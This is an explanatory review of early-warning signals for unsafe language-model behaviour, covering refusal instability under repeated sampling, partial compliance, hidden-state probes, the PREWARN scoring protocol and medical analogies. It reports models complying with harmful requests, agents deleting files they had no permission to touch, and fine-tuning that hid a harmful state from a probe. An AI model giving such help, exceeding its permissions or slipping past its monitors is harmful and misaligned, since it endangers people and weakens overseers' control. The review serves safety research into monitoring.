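# Early-warning signals of unsafe behaviour in language models, and whether signs of intermediate risk predict later failure

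## What is an early-warning signal, and how does it differ from detecting a failure?

In language-model safety, an early-warning signal, or leading indicator, is a measurement that rises before a model does something unsafe and predicts that it will. The unsafe behaviour might be a model giving instructions for a crime, or an AI agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. The measurement could be how often the model changes its answer when someone repeats the question, or a pattern in the numbers inside the network.

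Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and the training mostly works. Intermediate-risk prompts fall between those a model handles safely and those on which it reliably fails. The same model may refuse such a prompt on one attempt and help on the next. This inconsistency may be a sign that the model will fail more often later, or it may predict nothing. Testing which is true requires defined terms, and above all a clear distinction between detecting a failure and predicting one.

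### How a model writes a response

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with probability 0.33, or one of many less likely words. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 300-token response takes 300 such draws, each of which depends on all the text before it.

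The text at the start of this process is called the *prompt state*. It consists of the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far, including the user's latest request.

A setting called temperature controls how random each draw is. The software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between the scores. In an example with a four-word vocabulary from the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, the most probable word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at temperature 10 all four words are almost equally probable. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

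A model's answer to the same prompt can vary even at temperature zero, which should make it identical every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the total depends on that order. A tiny difference in the total can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts then diverge. *Instability* here means variation in the safety decision itself when someone samples the same prompt repeatedly or changes it slightly.

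### Refusal, partial compliance and full compliance

A model refuses when it withholds the harmful help, fully complies when it gives everything the user asked for, and partially complies when it gives some of the harmful help, with caveats or omissions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify responses only by the help they contain, because a model may say it is refusing and then supply the material anyway. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, they found 17% full and 4% partial compliance.

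The proportions can be quite different in other studies. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) labelled a response partial if it offered limited information with caveats or warnings. On 876 harmful prompts, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B complied partially in 10.9% of responses and fully in 5.9%. The two studies used different models and prompts, but they also defined partial compliance differently, so the results of a study that uses partial compliance as a warning sign depend partly on its definition.

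A partial answer is not necessarily a malfunction either. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method, introduced with GPT-5, that rewards the most helpful answer the safety rules allow. One test prompt asked for the battery type, wire length and current needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge. An older model, o3, gave the figures. GPT-5 declined to give specifics, pointed to the relevant standards and offered a checklist of questions for the manufacturer. Under Larsen's scheme, a judge could plausibly call GPT-5's answer either partial or a refusal, but it is what the developer wanted.

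*Full failure* means the unsafe behaviour a study is designed to predict. This is usually complete compliance with a harmful request or, for agents, a harmful action.

### What a monitor can examine

An output monitor evaluates text or actions the model has already produced. It is often a second language model used only to label responses as safe or harmful.

The alternative to monitoring a model's output is to examine its hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the network computes, as it processes a token, to represent the text up to that point. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict something from those numbers. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on hidden states from the 18th of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the last token of the prompt, to predict what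 the model would go on to do, including whether it would refuse. The model has not written anything at that point, so an output monitor would have nothing to check.

### Three tasks, one example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's email account, and the chatbot gives a 300-token response. It first warns that this is illegal, then explains how account recovery works in general, as any help page would. At token 120, it starts giving specific instructions for taking over the account. Token 120 is the *onset*, the point at which the failure begins.

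De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish three things a monitor might do with such a response:

- **Response classification** gives one verdict on the finished text. At token 300 the monitor labels the response harmful.
- **Failure detection** raises an alarm while the failure is under way, say at token 135, when several harmful words already exist.
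- **Early warning** raises an alarm before the onset, say at token 90, when everything written so far is still innocuous.

All three monitors are right about this response, but only the early warning leaves time to stop the model, steer it elsewhere or draw a fresh response before it writes any harmful instructions. If a product shows words as the model generates them, the user may read the harmful part before a monitor flags it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap the exposure window. A provider can close it by holding text back until a check finishes, but this delays the response. With agents, the check must finish before the model acts, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

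A monitor can warn about text that is still harmless, because a harmless opening can lead to harm in most of its continuations. Kavumba and colleagues sample several continuations of a half-written response, have a judge score each one for harm, and train a monitor to predict the average score. *AERIC* (2026) uses hidden states for the same purpose. One component of its monitor estimates whether harmful text will begin within a short horizon.

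*Lead time* is the distance from the first alarm to the onset. With the onset at token 120, the warning at token 90 has a lead time of 30 tokens, and the alarm at token 135 is 15 tokens late. Both figures depend on where an annotator places the onset. If the annotator decided that the general passage on account recovery, which starts at token 80, was already harmful help in this context, the alarm at token 90 would be a detection, not a warning, even though the monitor was the same.

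Suppose 40 of 1,000 such conversations turn harmful, a *base rate* of 4%. That is realistic for some settings. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.66% of 41,944 prompt-response pairs from seven open models were harmful, even though 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious. Suppose also that the early-warning monitor raises an alarm in 30 of the 40 harmful conversations, always before the onset, and in 48 of the 960 harmless ones, a *false-alarm rate* of 5%. Then 30 of its 78 alarms are genuine. If only 4 conversations in 1,000 turned harmful, the same monitor would produce about 3 genuine alarms and 50 false ones.

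The measure researchers report most often, *AUROC*, does not depend on the alarm threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 40 × 960 = 38,400 such pairs, and if the harmful conversation scores higher in 34,560 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

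AUROC can ignore timing. Evaluators often give each response the highest score it reaches anywhere in the text. A monitor whose score jumps at token 135 of every harmful response, and never in a harmless one, then has a perfect AUROC even though the jump comes too late to warn anyone. De Negri and colleagues designed their PREWARN protocol to score alarms against the onset for this reason. They cite a similar problem in medicine, found in an evaluation of a widely known hospital model for predicting sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

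### The hypothesis

The central hypothesis is that instability on an intermediate-risk prompt raises the probability of a later full failure *beyond what is already known from the observed failure rate*. The observed failure rate is the share of repeated samples that fail. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, estimates it by treating each sample as an independent trial. With r for that rate, the hypothesis reads:

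P(later failure | r, high instability) > P(later failure | r, low instability)

The condition on r matters most. Larsen found that, within each of four models, prompts with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable, with rank correlations between stability and compliance of −0.47 to −0.70. If a model sometimes fails on a prompt, those failures already show that the prompt is risky, without an instability score. In the simplest case, where every response is either a refusal or full compliance and the model complies with probability p, two independent samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so disagreement adds no information once p is known.

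Any extra information has to come from another source, such as partial answers, sensitivity to small rewordings, or hidden states. In the example of the former partner's email account, suppose two models are each asked the question 50 times. Both comply fully twice, so r is 4% for each. The first model refuses outright the remaining 48 times. The second refuses 28 times and gives partial help 20 times. According to the hypothesis, the second model is more likely to fail fully later. The rival explanation is that it has learned to give limited help with ambiguous requests and will never go further. Fifty samples of the same prompt can't show which explanation is right, because both fit the results.

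The hypothesis could also be true in a weaker sense, because partial answers might hint at an existing failure rate that the test used too few samples to detect. For example, a model that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in 20 samples about 36% of the time. Such a hint would be useful, but it would not show that instability leads to failure.

### Four meanings of "later"

"Later" can refer to four different things, and what connects the sign to the failure is different in each.

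| "Later" means | In the example | What connects the sign to the failure |
|---|---|---|
| A harsher prompt | In a new chat, the user asks for a way into a thousand strangers' accounts | The same trained network, and nothing else |
| A later token | General talk of account recovery turns into instructions | The same network, plus the text it has just written |
| A later turn or action | The user keeps pressing for ten messages, or an agent with a web browser starts trying passwords | The same network and the history so far, plus whatever the user or the outside world adds |
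| A later training step | The developer trains the model further, and a new version gives the instructions freely | The training process, which alters the network itself |

Evidence that early signs predict failure within a response does not establish that behaviour on a mild prompt predicts behaviour on a harsher one. Within a response, the model generates each token from the ones before it, so an early sentence can push the rest of the answer in a bad direction. The response to a mild prompt cannot influence the response to a harsher prompt in a fresh chat this way. The harsher prompt may even be easier for the model, since a mild request can be ambiguous where a harsh one is not. Larsen found that prompts with blatant words such as "bomb" or "kill" tended to get slightly more consistent decisions.

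Signals may also be less reliable the further ahead they have to predict. Ashok and May report that their probes did somewhat worse on prompts that led to longer outputs, and predicting an agent's action dozens of steps later may be harder still. Further training can also change the hidden states a probe relies on. De Negri and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning hid a harmful state from the probe meant to detect it.

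## How do models behave on prompts between clearly safe and clearly unsafe?

Which prompts are intermediate depends on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests in sets of three. Each set repeated the same task with a different target protein: a harmless human protein, a borderline one from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and a "dual-use" one such as a toxin under strict US controls. Each model received every prompt five times. The average refusal rate across models was 20.0% for the harmless proteins, 33.6% for the borderline ones and 41.8% for the dual-use ones.

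Few individual models look like that average:

| Model | Refusals, harmless target | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Grok 4.20 refuses borderline prompts at a rate between its rates for clearly safe and clearly unsafe ones, but Kimi K2.6 refuses nearly all of them and Llama 3.3 70B answers them all. Hedging did not peak in the middle either, since soft refusals, which are mostly partial compliance, made up 18.0% of responses on harmless targets and 13.5% on dual-use ones.

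Even Grok's 54% does not show that it wavers on individual prompts, because it could consistently refuse about half of the borderline prompts and answer the rest. Checking for wavering requires repeated answers to the same prompt.

### Asking the same question twenty times

In a study revised in October 2026, Larsen gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public collections, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

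A prompt "flips" if its 20 responses include at least two different labels. Larsen's other measure, the Safety Stability Index, is the share of a prompt's responses that have the most common label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if the index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses share a label.

| Model | Prompts that flip | Mean index | Unstable prompts | Responses that refuse |
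|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 0.965 | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 0.944 | 10.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 0.938 | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 0.938 | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Gemma, the most stable model, also refuses least. Its mean index of 0.965 implies that only 3.5% of its responses differed from the usual label for their prompt, yet 21.5% were not refusals. At least 18 of those 21.5 percentage points must therefore come from prompts where Gemma usually gave partial or full help, so part of its stability comes from consistently helping with harmful requests.

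Responses were less consistent at higher temperatures. When Larsen compared only the five responses at a single temperature, an average of 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

These five-sample flip rates are not comparable with the 20-sample rates in the table, because more samples give a prompt more chances to flip. If a model departs from its usual label 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one flip is about 23% with five samples and 64% with 20.

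The most unstable prompts (index below 0.5) were mostly requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics or passages from books. Responses to them varied between refusals, excerpts with a disclaimer, and the full text. Reproducing a song is a very different failure from explaining how to build a weapon, so this instability is weak evidence about the requests that safety teams worry about most.

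### What the stability index measures

The first row below is one of Larsen's own examples, a request for copyrighted content. The others are hypothetical.

| Refusals | Partial | Full compliance | Index | Full-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The second prompt counts as stable, although one answer in ten is a complete failure. The third gets a perfect score because the model always complies. Even when a prompt gets a perfect score from 20 refusals, the model can still fail on rare occasions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), drawing 10,000 responses per query increased the number of queries with at least one harmful response by a factor of 6 to 60.

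If there are only two outcomes, the index follows directly from the failure rate. Suppose the model complies fully with probability p and otherwise refuses. Over many samples, compliance has a share of p and refusal a share of 1 − p, and the index is whichever is larger:

index = max(p, 1 − p)

The index is 1 when the failure rate p is 0, falls to 0.5 when p is 0.5, and rises back to 1 when p is 1, so instability is greatest when the model fails half the time. Like disagreement between two samples, the index adds no information once p is known. It also loses information, because an index of 0.90 could mean a failure rate of either 10% or 90%. The index is slightly too high on average in small samples. A model that complies half the time will rarely split 20 responses evenly, so its index averages about 0.59 rather than 0.5.

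This arithmetic accounts for part of the link Larsen found between stability and compliance, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70. For prompts with p below one half, the stability index is 1 − p, so it falls as compliance rises. Among these prompts alone, the rank correlation is exactly −1 for any model, however it was trained.

The real correlations are weaker for two reasons. Prompts that a model nearly always answers also have a high index, and prompts that vary only between refusal and partial compliance have a low index even though they never produce a full failure. Neither reason supports the idea that an unstable prompt is becoming unsafe.

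Many of the prompts that drew any full compliance drew it often. Larsen took the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant response and computed the expected number of tries until the first such response, which is 1/p, where p is the probability of full compliance on each try. The median was 2, so in half of these combinations the model complied fully at least half the time.

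### What partial answers could add

The last two rows of the table have the same index, but the model fails 40% of the time in one and never in the other. The final row is the interesting one for early warning because the model gives eight partial answers even though its observed failure rate is zero. The index is a poor measure of these, since replacing all eight with full compliances leaves it unchanged. The share of partial answers, compared across prompts with the same failure rate, would be a better candidate.

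Larsen's data contain many such prompts. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped with three labels. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the figure fell to 11.4%, and when they counted as compliance, it fell to 17.8%. Subtraction splits the flipping prompts into three groups:

- 13.5% of all prompts varied between refusal and partial compliance and never got full compliance in 20 tries.
- 7.1% varied between partial and full compliance and never got a refusal.
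- 4.3% got at least one refusal and at least one full compliance.

Only a small share of the flipping comes from prompts that the model refuses on one attempt and fully helps with on another. More than half comes from prompts that sometimes get partial help but have not yet got full help. If instability can predict anything that the failure rate does not already show, these are the prompts to follow, either by sampling them repeatedly to forecast failure or by testing harsher versions of the same requests.

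Partial compliance is hard to label reliably. For two of the models, Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the same responses. At least one judge labelled 4,709 responses as partial compliance, but both did so for only 1,842 (39%). The overlap was 41% for full compliance and 91% for refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between human annotators on "partial refusal" was only 48.57%, and an automatic classifier found 41.67% of the cases.

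Researchers who use only two labels also draw the line in different places, so a vague outline of a crime could be labelled either compliance or refusal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) counts partial compliance as compliance if any general principles in a hedged answer are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the actionable details.

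Developers intend some partial answers. OpenAI trains models such as GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives. A model that gives guidance on one attempt and refuses on the next may therefore be behaving as intended both times.

### Flips that come from the judge or the server

The judge can label identical responses differently. Larsen checked for this at temperature 0, using prompts whose five responses matched exactly. The Claude judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge alone. The true number could be higher, because the check works only where all five responses match. The judge ran at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed.

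The measured rates also depend on which model judges the responses. The refusal rate for the same Llama 3.1 8B responses is 83.1% with Llama 3.1 70B as judge and 79.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so a good deal of flipping remains even when the judges agree. The drop does not measure judge error, because discarding contested responses also discards genuinely borderline ones.

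Human review can correct automatic counts by a larger margin when real changes in a model's safety decisions are rare. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a model's safety decision depends on how the server groups requests. Automatic scoring of three small models flagged 63 possible changes in decision. A human reviewer accepted 17 and attributed the rest to scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision.

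However, server effects did change some scores. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed, and 22 changed again on standard software, but none changed with software that makes the calculation independent of the batch.

Most changes in a response's wording don't change whether it is judged safe. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), rerunning the same test at temperature 0 produced identical responses only 12% to 58% of the time, but the safety verdict changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Across 15 models, Kadadekar found a correlation of 0.91 between how often the output changed and how often the label did, and recommends using unstable output to screen for fragile models. Some of this correlation is automatic because, judge errors aside, a label can't change unless the text does.

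### Changing the wording

Researchers can test stability by changing the prompt slightly, as well as by sampling the same prompt repeatedly. Small changes can have large effects. The o3 model gave full figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but refused when OpenAI asked for the same information in a request that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, with each ambiguous request put in five different wordings. On average, all five responses were safe for 53.24% of the ambiguous requests, and all five were unsafe for 21.39%. The remaining 25.37% got a mix of safe and unsafe responses. The differences in wording seemed to cause this, but many of the models ran at their default temperatures, so random sampling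 must account for some of it.

This is evidence that newer and larger models than Larsen's are also inconsistent on ambiguous requests. The kind of inconsistency differs between models. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives unsafe answers zero, the usefulness of GPT-5.4's answers varied by an average of 0.27 between wordings, but by only 0.08 among the safe answers. Most of its variation came from some answers being safe and others unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 0.32 and 0.23, so its safe answers often differed considerably in how much they helped. A warning system that treated both kinds of variation as instability would raise many alarms about Sonnet when all its answers were safe.

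Uppaal and colleagues also found that their judge rated vague, high-level answers to the ambiguous requests unsafe slightly more often than direct answers (58.14% versus 52.06%). Answers that turned the request into a safer task and helped with that instead were rated unsafe 18.65% of the time. Some apparent partial compliance may therefore already be the failure rather than an early warning of it. The judge's reliability is a limitation here too. On ambiguous prompts, its harm scores, which run from 0 to 3, differed from human scores by 0.78 on average, while human annotators differed from one another by 0.56.

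### Is the response more harmful than the prompt?

Severity scores offer a finer measure than refusal labels. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators write 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, from safe to high. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once, with content filters switched off. The annotators then graded prompts and responses separately on the same scale.

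The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61.04% of pairs, equally harmful in 35.76% and more harmful in 3.20%. A response can't be less harmful than a safe prompt, so the 854 harmful prompts are a better basis for judging the models. The response was less harmful on 763 of these (89.3%), equally harmful on 83 and more harmful on 8. Sexual content carried over most often. About a quarter of sexual prompts got a sexual response, while 7% to 11% of prompts in the other categories got a response in the same category.

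Of the 40 responses that were more harmful than their prompts, 32 answered prompts that the annotators had graded as completely safe. Nearly all of those 32 reached only the lowest harmful level. In one case, a user remarked that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the model explained how it crushed fingers.

The other eight stayed on the topic of an already harmful prompt and added detail. One of them gave safety advice about restraints to a user who had described an interest in bondage, and it got the highest severity grade because its instructions were explicit. A higher grade therefore does not always mean that the model failed in the ordinary sense.

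The severity of a prompt is a crude predictor of whether the response will be harmful. A provider that reviewed only the responses to harmful prompts would have to read 854 responses to catch 109 of the 141 harmful ones. These proportions depend on the mix of prompts, which the annotators chose to cover every severity level rather than to resemble real traffic. The data also include only one response per prompt, so they can't show whether a second attempt would have been more harmful.

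Hu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 600 public prompts and six models, using GPT-5 as the grader. Responses to harmful prompts were less harmful than the prompts 86.6% of the time, close to the original figure. The share of all responses that were more harmful than their prompts ranged from 3.5% for GPT-4.1 to 9.7% for Grok 4. These numbers are much less certain than those based on human grades. When GPT-5 graded the original responses, it found only 48% of the harm that the annotators marked, and 77% of its harm labels were false alarms.

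## What would show that a signal gives early warning?

Alarms before a failure begins are evidence of early warning only if the researchers fixed the threshold in advance and the alarms occur more often than they would by chance. PREWARN, the protocol from De Negri and colleagues, requires both and works for any failure with an identifiable first token.

### Scoring alarms against the onset

The test has four steps:

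1. Annotators mark which responses fail, and where each failure begins, in a validation set and a separate test set.
2. The researchers choose a false-alarm budget, such as 5%. They set the threshold to the lowest value at which no more than 5% of the healthy validation responses raise an alarm, and then freeze it.
3. They run the monitor over the test responses token by token. At each token it may use only what was available at that moment.
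4. They compare the alarms with the onset, scoring those before it separately from those after it.

Fixing the threshold before testing stops researchers from picking whichever value looks best on the test set. When the failure is harmful content, missing it may be worse than a false alarm, so a developer could limit the share of failures missed rather than false alarms.

| Measure | Definition |
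|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failing responses with any alarm, early or late |
| Early-warning rate | Among failing responses with an alarm, the share whose first alarm comes before the onset |
| Lead | Median distance between the first alarm and the onset |
| Warning coverage | Share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the monitor flags |
| Pre-window coverage | Share of all earlier tokens that it flags |

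Several of these measures mislead if read alone. The early-warning rate leaves out failures that raised no alarm, so it needs to be read with the detection rate. Warning coverage needs to be read with pre-window coverage, because a monitor that flags nearly everything scores equally high on both.

The early-warning rate also needs to be compared with chance, because if failures tend to start late in a response, many random alarms will precede them. PREWARN estimates the chance level by flagging tokens at random, just often enough to use up the same false-alarm budget.

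Other scoring rules allow later alarms. Kavumba and colleagues count an alarm as timely if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so an alarm halfway through that sentence scores the same as one before it.

### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues tried the protocol on repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it reaches its length limit. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts on mathematics, code, instruction following and medicine. The models were Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Between 3% and 9% of responses in the main test set looped. Claude Sonnet 5 located the start of each loop, and human reviewers checked its annotations in the test sets.

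Response-level AUROC is almost worthless for judging early warning of loops. Every loop runs to the length limit, so a rule that triggers only at the last permitted token has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although it triggers too late to give any warning. Even random alarms score between 0.88 and 0.90, because looping responses are longer and give them more chances to go off.

The monitors of interest were linear probes on the models' hidden states, trained to fire from 256 tokens before the onset. De Negri and colleagues compared them with simple formulas, such as the share of recent word sequences that repeat earlier ones. Multiplying the detection rate by the early-warning rate gives the share of *all* loops that had an alarm before the onset. At the 5% budget it was:

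| Model | Probe | Best simple rule | Random alarms | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 28% | 8% | 172 tokens before the onset |
| Llama | 59% | 36% | 10% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 26% | 20% | 6% | 108 tokens after |

The probes gave early warning of most loops on Apertus and Llama. On Mistral they raised an alarm for 99% of loops, but usually too late to give early warning. De Negri and colleagues suggest that Mistral's hidden states may contain little or no sign of a loop until it begins.

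They also conclude that no simple rule warns much more often than random alarms. That is true of the early-warning rate, which covers only the loops where an alarm went off, and random alarms go off in only about a third of loops. Across all loops, the best simple rule warned about three and a half times as often as random alarms. But these rules also flagged much of the text long before the onset, so they may be reacting to repetitive writing rather than to the coming loop.

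A further experiment shows how little AUROC depends on when alarms occur. De Negri and colleagues altered the scores from three Apertus probes but kept the highest score in each response. When they shuffled the scores within each response, the first alarm came before the onset in 95% to 96% of loops. When they erased every score except the highest, this fell to 1% or 2%. The AUROC did not change, because it depends only on the highest score.

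The probes do worse in harder tests. With a false-alarm budget of 1%, the early-warning rate dropped to 43% on Apertus, 18% on Llama and 8% on Mistral. The researchers also tested the probes at the 5% budget on two sources of prompts kept out of training and validation, competitive programming and medical reasoning. The rate was 20% on Llama, 12% on Mistral and 46% on Apertus, though the Apertus figure is based on only 24 loops. False alarms fell to about 0.3%, so the frozen threshold was stricter than necessary on the new prompts, and a lower one might have warned more often. An operator facing unfamiliar prompts would have the same problem, since only the old threshold would be available. Probes that also adjust the network layers beneath them lost less on the new sources, but they need a second pass through those layers.

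The probes may also partly measure response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically start after a healthy response would have ended, so length alone is evidence of looping.

Errors in marking where a loop begins also matter. Reviewers kept the judge's onset in 74% of Apertus loops, 92% of Llama loops and 87% of Mistral loops. In ten Apertus responses, the judge had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, which would have made alarms raised inside the loop look like early warnings.

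De Negri and colleagues show that hidden states can give real warning of loops in some models, but they leave harmful content to future work. Their results are not evidence that harmful answers can be foreseen in the same way. A reader can usually point to the first repeated passage in a loop, but two careful readers may disagree about which sentence of a chemistry answer first becomes dangerous.

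### Late alarms in hospitals

Medicine has more experience with early-warning systems, including some that turned out to be late. The hospital model that De Negri and colleagues cite is the Epic Sepsis Model. It is built into a widely used US system for medical records and scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined its scores for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to three different points in the stay:

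| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so alerting staff about patients picked at random would have worked about as well.

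In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so these orders could raise its score. Hospitals also have less data on a patient early in a stay, which explains part of the decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell between the second and third rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, which suggests that its scores depended on doctors' judgement.

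Alarms also came late in everyday use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported a median lead time of zero minutes across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, and it passes the test that the first one failed. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before staff acted. In the cases the model caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted, depending on the site.

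Most of the new version's alerts were still false: at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, even though the developers had tuned the model to each site. Using one site's threshold at another could therefore have produced far too many alerts or missed most cases.

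The antibiotic orders were already in the record when the model made its prediction, so the problem with the first version was not ordinary data leakage, in which a model uses information from the future. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such leakage from information that is available on time but exists only because someone has noticed the danger.

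A monitor of chatbot conversations could take the same shortcut. A user's complaint about an earlier refusal is a good sign of trouble, but it appears only because the model has already treated the request as dangerous. A fair test would also measure the monitor on conversations cut off before the first refusal or filter alert.

Yang and colleagues also describe a reliable way to set the onset. Reviewers see only the information available at each moment, not the later outcome or the model's score. They record the last point at which the change was not yet recognisable and the first point at which it was. An alarm before that interval counts as early, and an alarm within it is left undecided. This method would suit harmful answers, where marking a single token as the onset gives a false impression of precision.

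### How far ahead, and for how long?

PREWARN counts any alarm before the onset as early, whether it comes one token ahead or two thousand. Researchers who predict epileptic seizures use stricter definitions. *The seizure prediction characteristic* (Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues, 2003) requires two periods for every alarm. The *seizure prediction horizon* is the minimum notice a patient or device needs to respond. The *seizure occurrence period* comes next and is the window in which the seizure should happen. A prediction is correct only if the seizure begins in that window.

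How early a warning must come depends on the response it will trigger. An implanted device might need a few seconds, while a swimmer needs enough time to get out of the water. For a language model, the warning time could be the few tokens it takes to stop a chatbot's generation or the time a person needs to review an agent's next action.

A long window makes prediction too easy. If alarms occur at random at a rate of F per hour, the chance of at least one in a window of W hours is:

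P = 1 − e^(−F × W)

With one false alarm an hour and a 50-minute prediction window, random alarms would predict 57% of seizures by chance, and alarms at regular intervals would predict 83%. Winterhalder and colleagues therefore require any seizure prediction method to beat both.

One method was tested on 582 hours of brain recordings from 21 patients, which included 88 seizures. With a 30-minute window, it caught 21% to 42% of the seizures at rates of 1 to 3.6 false alarms a day. By the formula, random alarms at the higher rate would catch about 7%, so the method clearly did better than chance.

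It was still far from usable in daily life. Outside hospital, patients like these have about three seizures a month. Even for a method that predicted every seizure, 97% of alarms would be false at a rate of 0.15 false alarms an hour.

Alarms that stay on cause a related problem. *Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (2026), a study of low blood pressure during surgery, points out that counting every event during an active alert as correctly predicted can reward an alert that never switches off. The same problem can arise with a monitor that marks a whole conversation as risky from its second message. Its alert should count as a warning only if it specifies a period in which failure is expected, and as a false alarm if that period passes safely.

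### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

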